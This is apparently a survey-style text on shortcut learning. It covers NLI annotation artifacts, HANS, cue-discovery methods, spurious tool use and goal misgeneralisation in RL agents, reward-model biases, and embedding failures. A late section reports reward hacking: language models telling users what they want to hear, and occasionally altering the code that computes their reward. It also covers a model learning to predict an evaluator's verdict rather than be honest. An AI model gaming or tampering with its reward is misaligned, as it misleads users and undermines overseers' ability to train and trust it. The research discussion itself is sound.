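The people who write a text dataset leave traces in its wording, much as hospitals leave traces in X-rays. Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it definitely true), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

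*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, a large NLI dataset. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" follows from the premise, while "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts it. The neutral hypothesis adds that she is selling the sticks to support her family.

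Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), and many used the same quick methods, such as making the premise vaguer, adding a reason, or adding "not". Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of test examples in SNLI and 53.9% in MNLI. Always choosing the most common label would be right about 35% of the time. Words like "nobody" and "never" indicated contradiction, "because" indicated neutral, and "outdoors" and "animal" indicated entailment. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

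The team then split the test sets by whether this classifier got each example right. On SNLI, the best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Some of the second group may be harder for other reasons, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the models used the cues. Deleting the easy examples from the training data can create new cues. If every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would become a sign of the other two labels.

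### Word overlap and the HANS test

A model that reads both sentences can also take shortcuts by comparing them. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested three such shortcuts, each a special case of the one before.

| Rule | The premise entails any hypothesis that is | Example where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
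| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

These rules usually work on MNLI. In its training set, 2,158 examples support the lexical overlap rule and 261, or about 11% of the combined total, contradict it. In 133 of those 261, only the premise contains a negation, so a model could learn a separate rule for negation and keep the overlap rule.

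McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS with 30,000 examples, and the rules give the wrong answer on half of them. They trained four models on MNLI and then tested them on HANS, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, rules right | Overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA, ignores word order | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
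| ESIM, reads words in sequence | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN, uses a parse tree | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT, a pretrained transformer | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The models answered "entailment" almost every time. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, but their accuracy was similar whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they were probably not using these rules.

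Euclidean distance can illustrate why word overlap is a poor guide to entailment. If each sentence is represented by a vector of its word counts, "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" have the same vector, so the distance between them is 0, although neither entails the other. "The lawyer was advised by the actor" does entail "The actor advised the lawyer", but those two are √2 apart because the first has the extra words "was" and "by". Learned sentence embeddings can have a related problem with negation.

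BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, although it did well on other tests that require telling subject from object. As with the birds on the wrong background, it probably had the information but had not learned to use it for this task. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% in every category. But when they left out the passive sentences that entail their hypotheses, BERT got all of those wrong. The training data still contained passives that don't entail their hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "no entailment".

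### What newer models do on these tests

These failures are specific to the models of their time. *UNMASK* reports that even RoBERTa, a 2019 model with BERT's architecture and more pretraining, averaged 74.5% on HANS, compared with 52.4% for BERT.

Developers of large language models (LLMs) rarely report NLI results. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, therefore tested six models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, on five NLI benchmarks including HANS. Without examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on most of the benchmarks, but a single example improved their scores considerably. All 40 of the errors they examined from the largest model on MNLI involved some ambiguity.

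Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, provide more recent evidence. They deleted all the nouns from NLI examples, which often makes them impossible for people to answer, and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

R = 100 · (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and chance is 33.3%, R is about 65. A high R is a bad sign because it means much of the task can be done without the words that carry the meaning. Models that answered directly kept 36–72% of their advantage over chance on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a benchmark for which people were asked to write hypotheses that would fool strong models.

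One possible explanation is that the models had memorised MNLI. To rule this out, the researchers built new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other LLMs wrote the hypotheses, either in the style of MNLI or with instructions to avoid its best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. The table shows results for five of the eight models. In each cell, the first number is for MNLI-style examples and the second for examples without the cues.

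| Model | Accuracy on intact text | R without nouns | R with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 / 97.3 | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 / 98.0 | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 / 94.6 | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 / 96.6 | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2 / 93.9 | 50 / 42 | – |

When nouns were removed from the examples, all eight models did better on the MNLI-style set than on the other set. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested did better on the other set. So current models can use the old cues, and they can't have memorised these examples. The two sets also differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length, and usually only one volunteer labelled each example.

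This doesn't show that the models need the cues. When the nouns are removed, a cue may be the best information left, and using it is reasonable. All eight models scored at least 93% on intact examples without the cues.

Newer data still contains these cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also predict labels from the hypothesis alone when LLMs had written the dataset. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLMs generally did worse at drawing inferences from metaphors when the two sentences shared fewer words, though those examples may also have been harder.

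### When sentence structure signals the subject

A sentence's grammatical pattern can also become a cue. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. If most questions with this pattern are about geography, a model might learn to answer with a country whenever it sees the pattern. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) describes a model that answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same structure.

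They tested the idea by fine-tuning OLMo 2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 artificial sentences:

1. They took pairs of names from a database of Wikipedia facts, such as Paris and France, and grouped them by relation, such as country, birthplace or genre.
2. They gave each relation its own sequence of parts of speech.
3. They wrote two sentences by hand for each sequence, used Claude to produce more, and checked the results. For the country relation, one sentence says that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France.
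4. They then tested whether the model could supply the second name, using either the relation's own structure or one from another subject.

They also tested sentences that kept the structure but used antonyms or random words, and paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed the structure. Each cell below shows the accuracy with the familiar structure for that subject, followed by the accuracy with a structure from another subject.

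| Model size | Training wording | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% / 42% | 90% / 41% | 24% / 25% | 53% / 44% |
| 7 billion | 92% / 51% | 90% / 49% | 22% / 27% | 75% / 63% |
| 13 billion | 94% / 40% | 93% / 56% | 13% / 24% | 84% / 50% |

Moving a familiar sentence structure to another subject cut accuracy by 41 to 54 percentage points with the training wording, and larger models did no better. Replacing words with their antonyms barely changed accuracy as long as the structure stayed with its usual subject. Replacing them with random words lowered it, so the "France" example is not typical of these models.

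The experiment's design makes the drop less surprising. Every sentence states only that two things are related, to avoid giving away the subject, so the sentence pattern is one of the few clues to which relation is meant. If a pattern has always gone with genres, there is some reason not to answer "France" when "Paris" appears in it. The experiment shows that models can learn to associate structure with subject, but not that they would follow structure over meaning if the sentence clearly stated the relation.

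Shaib and colleagues also tested already trained models on tasks from FlanV2, a training collection made by putting examples into fixed templates. In one test, the models classified the sentiment of tweets from prompts reworded with synonyms. OLMo 2 7B scored 85% on familiar combinations of task and template and 48% on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36% and GPT-4o-mini from 100% to 44%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

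But the researchers didn't know exactly which combinations the models had seen in training. They counted a combination as familiar if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. A model that fails on one wording will often fail on a close variant, whatever the reason, so this way of sorting probably produces some of the drop.

They also call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on these tasks. They acknowledge that they did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

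### Finding a cue and testing whether a model uses it

HANS and the sentence structures both required someone to think of the shortcut first. UNMASK automates this search and then checks whether a classifier really depends on what it finds:

1. **Propose.** An LLM reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether the hypothesis contains "never".
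2. **Filter.** The code runs on 5,000 examples. The method keeps patterns that go with a label more often than chance would explain, both in one part of the data and in a separate part.
3. **Screen.** The method looks at examples where the pattern is present but suggests the wrong label. If the classifier uses the pattern, it should choose that wrong label unusually often.
4. **Edit.** A second LLM rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a third LLM checks the meaning.
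5. **Compare.** If the classifier uses the pattern, its probability for the associated label should fall after the edit.

On MNLI, the first two steps reduced 625 candidates to ten. The last step confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten. An odds ratio of 2.86 means that the odds of the label are 2.86 times as high with the cue as without it.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Change in probability after removal | Model that uses it |
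|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

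A model need not use a strong correlation, but the last row, which UNMASK presents as proof of this, is poor evidence for it. Removing the cue had nearly as large an average effect as removing negation. The cue appears in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm the effect. RoBERTa's results are more convincing, since it barely responded to three cues that BERT used.

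An edit can also change more than its target. When several cues occur together, the method removes them all, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each cue. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 still had the right label. The method can't handle cues that don't fit in a line of code, such as a topic or a writing style.

Once the cues are known, they can serve as group labels. On toxic comments, retraining the last layer with these automatic labels raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about as high as Kirichenko and colleagues had achieved with hand-made labels. The same retraining did not help on NLI, where the best method combined the main model with a simple one trained only on the cues, so that the main model gained less from learning them. This method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%.

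The method can't be used to decide which cues are legitimate. In film reviews, words like "terrible" predicted the label, but edits that kept the sentiment hardly changed BERT's predictions. UNMASK treats this as the right outcome, because such words express what the task measures. For toxic comments, however, its list of spurious cues includes insults such as "idiot", which also seem to be part of the task. Removing these insults had the largest effect of any cue, about 67 points in BERT.

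### Changed names, numbers and clauses in mathematics

Grok 4.7 was the only reasoning model that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested. When nouns were removed, it kept 43% of its advantage over guessing on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, a much smaller gap between the two datasets than for most of the other models. But on the new examples, it did better when the old cues were present. This result comes from one model and a few hundred examples, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

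Most recent work on this question uses mathematics problems. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school problems from the GSM8K benchmark and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Scores fell for the 25 models they tested, and they suggested that the models were not really reasoning. In a separate test, they added clauses that did not affect the answer. For example, a problem about counting apples might mention that five of them are small, and a model might wrongly subtract five. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

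The result for names and numbers has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for the 50 versions of a problem being related. Only eight showed a significant change. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight models. The effect also disappeared in five of the eight under all four alternative prompts.

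A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that there is no effect. A score of 80 out of 100 problems has a standard error of four percentage points, so a test built on 100 originals can easily miss a small drop. Some small models still seem to have the problem. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters all scored lower on the altered problems than on GSM8K. Training focused on the relations between quantities raised the score of one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, from 52.9% to 79.6% on the altered problems.

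Having the model write a program doesn't necessarily help. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a method that had the model write code was the least robust to new names and numbers. The computer does the arithmetic correctly, but the answer is still wrong if the model translated the problem into the wrong equation.

Irrelevant clauses also cause less trouble than they used to. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* used the same 100 problems and found that distracting context made performance collapse in only one of the models it tested, the small GPT-4o-mini. Most changes of format and phrasing also had little effect on stronger models.

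When an added clause causes errors, the cause may be its meaning, its length or the extra number it contains. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates these by testing a harmless clause with the same length and the same digits. Any remaining difference must come from what the original clause seems to require. Extra length alone lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. If the remaining errors come from the clause's meaning, the model does respond to meaning, but it treats a true but irrelevant statement as an instruction to calculate.

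Models differ more clearly on harder problems. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, in 13 ways that leave the mathematics unchanged. For example, they reversed the letters of each word or interleaved the text with a second problem. They explained the rule in the prompt. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the altered prompts. Among five open-weight reasoning models, average accuracy fell by up to 54%, and some individual changes reduced accuracy by 100%.

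Those drops are weaker evidence of shortcuts than the HANS results. On HANS, a specific rule predicted which wrong answer the models would give. In this test, a model must decode the text before it can start on the problem, and its answer counts as wrong if it runs out of space. Golikov and colleagues also gave the models several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open-weight models did worse when more problems came before it, so some of their failures come from handling long text.

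## Agents that learn the wrong cue or the wrong goal

Surface cues in a prompt can affect a language model's actions as well as its answers. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an agent with two tools, web search and a Python interpreter. The agent was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and the rewarded ones become more likely.

### A tag that triggers a web search

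The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Its training set had 500 factual questions, which usually require a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually require Python. In the main experiment, every factual question had an irrelevant tag and no mathematics problem did. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

For each question the model wrote eight attempts, and training made the attempts with above-average reward more likely. Suppose four attempts use search and three of those are right, but only one of the other four is. The average reward is 0.5 overall, 0.75 with a search and 0.25 without. The update therefore makes the model more likely to search after prompts with features like this one's, including its tag. Nothing in training shows that the tag is irrelevant, because it never appears on a mathematics problem.

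The team then gave the trained agents mathematics problems with and without the tag. DeepMath supplied the training problems, and GSM8K contains easier school problems. The table shows how often the agents searched.

| Tag used in training | DeepMath, with tag | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with tag | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label naming a web index as the source | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
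| An instruction to put the answer between "answer" tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| The word "REFERENCE" in brackets | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

Before training, the model searched on at most 0.4% of these problems, with or without a tag. After training on the same questions without tags, it searched on at most 3.9%. The tags therefore caused most of the searches.

Someone who checked only the final answers could easily miss this. With the web index label, the agent searched 40% of the time, but its accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label. The answer instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

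In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues added programming tags, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems. These tags caused little or no extra use of Python on factual questions. During training, accuracy rose on factual questions but not on mathematics, so they suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well.

Agents trained without tags ended up about equally accurate on the two kinds of test question, but their accuracy had risen from about 25% to 55.2% on factual questions and fallen from about 58% to 56.4% on mathematics. The shortcut seems to form when training changes how the agent uses a tool, whether or not the agent ends up better at that task.

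The meaning of the tag also mattered. When the factual questions carried the programming tags instead, those tags raised searches on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 percentage points. The programming tags were as predictive as the web index label, but apparently less available to a model whose pretraining had linked labels like "web index" with looking things up.

With the answer instruction, the effect on DeepMath fell from 21.7 points to 11.7 when only 80% of the tagged training questions were factual, and to zero when 70% were. Each condition had only one training run, so the threshold is approximate.

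As a remedy, the team had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. Searches on tagged mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less, with no clear loss of accuracy. But an agent that never searched would do equally well on this test. The results for the remedy don't include factual questions, so we can't tell from them whether the agent still searches when it should.

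### The coin at the end of the level

The agent in the tool experiment was still trying to answer the question, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

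The agent sometimes hit the coin on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that ignored the screen and chose randomly among moves to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

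Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin randomly in some training levels. Doing so in 2% of them, or about 2,000 levels, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. On Waterbirds, networks still learned a shortcut when 5% of the training pictures, or 240, were mismatched. One possible reason for the difference is that a network can memorise 240 pictures more easily than 2,000 game levels.

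The kind of variation matters too. In a maze game, the same team trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. Spreading the cheese over a small region around the corner helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Knowing that an agent has the wrong goal doesn't reveal which goal it has. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin, the end wall and the far right were all in the same place. Researchers made the end wall permeable to separate reaching the wall from reaching the far right, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The agent also had a critic, which estimates future reward and is used to train the component that chooses actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to it, so the two components had learned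 different shortcuts.

### Keeping the skill but not the goal

When conditions change, a classifier can only give wrong labels, but an agent can fail in two ways. It may lose its skill and get stuck, or it may use its skill to reach the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this second failure by the agent's behaviour, which fits a different task from the intended one even though the agent could still do the intended one. The definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal explicitly.

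Their example of both failures is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it often had an expert partner to follow. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner, even though it could see the penalties it was receiving. Because it followed skilfully, it did far worse than an agent moving at random.

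Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent's behaviour in new situations fits a consistent goal. They used 108 agents trained to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then gave each agent pairs of objects to choose between, including colours and shapes it had never seen. They fitted a single score for each object using some of the pairs. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

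Shape generally affected these choices more than colour. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, however, colour had more effect. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature has more effect evidently depends on the details of the task and training.

Some of Brown and Young's agents learned one goal and then another, and kept some preference for the first. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents learned less about the new goal's shape, which resembles gradient starvation.

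Rare exceptions have little effect on ordinary reinforcement learning, for much the same reason as in classifiers. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal can reduce reward, and scale the total reward on each level to lie between 0 and 1. An agent with the wrong goal loses no reward on the other levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce this agent.

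An alternative to ordinary training is to minimise regret on the levels where it is largest. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward on the same level. This is similar to training for the worst group, but an automatic procedure searches for the high-regret levels, so nobody has to label them. Versions of this method prevented agents from learning the wrong goal more often than ordinary training did, but not always. They require a simulator that can produce the rare levels and a reward that is correct on them.

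### Correlations that the agent creates

An agent's actions determine what it sees next, whereas a classifier's training set doesn't normally depend on what the classifier does. The agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, can therefore create a spurious correlation that isn't in the environment. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

In one maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. Remembering the signal solves the task from any position. But a trained agent always takes one path after green and another after purple, so its position soon reveals which signal it saw. It can then forget the signal and still choose correctly.

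The team tested this by adding a patch of ice that made the agent slide from one path to the other. The results depended on which data the agent learned from:

- With PPO, a method that trains only on data from the current policy, performance on the icy maze rose at first and then fell as the agent settled into its routes.
- With DQN, which stores old experience and reuses it, the agent kept choosing correctly when it stored 100,000 steps but got worse when it stored only 10,000.
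- Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but random noise was not enough in another task.

More data from a settled agent would therefore strengthen the correlation. *Breaking Habits* (2025) contrasts this with imitation learning, where the learner copies someone else's behaviour and does not contribute to the correlation.

An agent's growing skill can also take it into situations it hasn't seen. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time until it learned to leave some standing.

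### Reward models that learn superficial cues

In these games a simple rule sets the reward. For chatbots, the reward often comes from another neural network, called a reward model. People choose between pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r so that the probability of people preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

If people tend to choose longer answers, a chatbot's reward model can learn to reward length. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to get high scores from that model.

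*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a right answer of similar length, and a padded version of the right answer that was nearly three times as long. Padding shouldn't affect how often a reward model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. The oldest model did no better than chance when the right answer was short, but it usually chose the right answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred the short wrong answer to the padded right one.

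All five models also penalised answers that expressed uncertainty. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they could otherwise judge correctly.

Some of these cues are easy to remove. The team found the direction p in a reward model's representation that separates padded answers from concise ones, and subtracted that part from each representation h:

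h_new = h − (p·h)p, where p has length 1.

In the oldest model, the correlation between length and reward on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The same approach failed for agreement with the user because it reduced agreement with right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for answer length from the reward. The answers became shorter, but the model became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change. Restyling ImageNet pictures similarly replaced one frequency shortcut with another.

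### Shortcuts and flawed rewards

A chatbot that pads its answers and an agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun both do something their designers didn't want, but only the chatbot's reward was wrong. Its reward model gives padded answers higher scores. In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level always happened together in training, so the agent earned the same reward whichever goal it learned.

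Langosco and colleagues suggest telling these failures apart by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. The agent that misses the coin scores badly, so it has taken a shortcut, whereas the chatbot that pads its answers scores well, so it is exploiting a flaw in the reward. Such exploitation is usually called reward hacking or specification gaming, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as often optimising the objective exactly as specified.

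The two problems need different fixes. Moving the coin in some training levels works because the agent then earns more reward by pursuing the intended goal. More varied questions won't stop a chatbot from padding its answers if the reward model still scores padded answers higher, so someone has to correct the reward.

The two problems can occur together. The reward model takes a shortcut when it learns from people's choices to judge answers by their length, and the chatbot then exploits that flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes another combination, in which language models learned to exploit minor flaws in their rewards, for example by telling users what they wanted to hear. In new situations, these models occasionally altered the code that computed their reward.

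Even a reward that is correct throughout training can leave the goal ambiguous. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent trained on an evaluator's verdicts may learn to predict the verdict instead of being honest. The two goals lead to different behavior only when the evaluator makes a mistake.

Sometimes we can't tell from the training records which problem occurred. InstructGPT, an early chatbot from OpenAI, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery shop, although its developers had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had seen few harmful questions in training, so always giving an informative answer earned as much reward as doing so only when it would do no harm. If so, the model learned a shortcut, but the reward itself may have been flawed. The developers had told the raters who compared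 answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred harmful advice. One of the developers guessed that the raters had disagreed with each other on such questions.

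## Image and text embeddings that place different meanings close together

Many systems use a network only for its embeddings. An image search engine computes one vector for the query and one for every stored picture, then returns the pictures whose vectors are closest to the query's. Document search and recommendations often work the same way. All of these systems rely on items with close embeddings being similar in whatever way matters to the user.

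### Why people trust these distances

Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity, as the stars and moons example showed. Blurring a photograph also makes it look very different while moving it only a short pixel distance from the original. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) tested whether distances inside a trained network match human judgement better. They collected 484,000 judgements. For each one, a person saw a small patch of a photograph and two altered versions, and chose the version that looked closer to the original.

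To compare two patches, the team scaled the vector of filter responses at each position to length 1 in several layers of a network. They then averaged the squared Euclidean distances between the patches' vectors over positions and added up the layers. Because the vectors have length 1, this gives the same ranking as cosine similarity. The table shows how often each measure agreed with a person's choice; guessing would give 50%.

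| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between pixels | 63.2% |
| SSIM, a hand-designed measure | 63.1% |
| Distance in VGG | 67.0% |
| Distance in SqueezeNet | 68.6% |
| Distance in AlexNet | 68.9% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

The networks close between a third and a half of the gap between pixel distance and a person in how often they agree with human judgments. A measure that always matched the majority could in principle do better than a person. If four out of five people prefer one version, choosing it agrees with 80% of them, while a typical person agrees with the others 68% of the time.

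Networks with random weights did little better than pixel distance, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result. Networks trained without labels did about as well as those trained to classify. Features that worked better for classification also tended to match human judgments better. However, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later evidence that this relationship can reverse, and it proposes a measure that needs no deep features.

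The patches were only 64 pixels wide, partly to keep the meaning of the picture from influencing people's choices. The experiment therefore supports using these distances to judge visible damage to an image, but it provides much less evidence about whether two pictures with close embeddings mean the same thing.

### Pictures that CLIP places together

CLIP, the network that learns to match pictures with captions, supplies the vision for many multimodal models, which are language models that accept pictures. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a way to find pictures that it confuses:

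1. Compute embeddings of a large set of pictures with CLIP and with DINOv2, a network that learned from pictures without captions.
2. Keep the pairs whose cosine similarity is above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2.
3. Look at each pair, find a detail that differs, and write a question about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.
4. Put the question to a multimodal model separately for each picture, and give credit only if both answers are right.

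The resulting test has 150 pairs, and guessing gets 25% of them right. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat guessing, and GPT-4V scored more than 50 percentage points below people. Scores below 25% suggest that models often gave the same answer for both pictures, which always gets the pair wrong.

The researchers used GPT-4 to sort the missed details into nine kinds: direction, the presence of particular features, an object's state, number, relative position, colour, physical structure, written text and viewpoint. They then tested how well ten CLIP-type models matched pictures to descriptions, using 15 pairs for each kind. More parameters and training data clearly helped only with colour and state. No model matched more than 27% of the pairs for direction, particular features or text. The largest model,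 with 5 billion parameters, averaged 33.3% over all nine kinds, while a model a fifth of its size averaged 39.3%. With only 15 pairs for each kind, though, one pair changes a model's score for that kind by almost seven percentage points.

If CLIP causes the errors, adding a different visual encoder should help. Replacing three-quarters of the CLIP features in LLaVA, an early multimodal model, with DINOv2 features raised its score from 5.5% to 18.7% but made it worse at following instructions. Using both sets of features side by side raised the score to 16.7% without making it worse at following instructions. The same change raised the newer LLaVA-1.5 from 24.7% to 28.0%. All these scores are below or barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A model's score would also rise towards 25% if it detected a difference between the pictures but chose its answers at random, so the gains are weak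 evidence that the models identified the right detail.

Newer models seem much better at interpreting images, so the 2023 scores are probably a poor guide to current models. On *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a different test of visual weaknesses, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well above Gemini 2.5 Pro but still did not get a perfect score.

### A sentence and its negation

Text embeddings have a similar problem with the word "not". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from American federal regulations, a long sentence about funding that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98, so the sentence with the opposite meaning was closer.

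Word-count vectors give the same order, since the negation adds one word and the harmless change adds two, which puts them at Euclidean distances of 1 and √2 from the original sentence. However, this comparison covers only one pair of sentences and one embedding model.

Cao (2025) tested more models in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*. One example compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. The table shows five of the nine models.

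| Embedding model | Similarity to paraphrase | Similarity to negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

This example is worse than average. On sentence pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent, the models placed the paraphrase closer to the original sentence than the negation 77% of the time. When the paraphrase was looser, the negation was closer about half the time.

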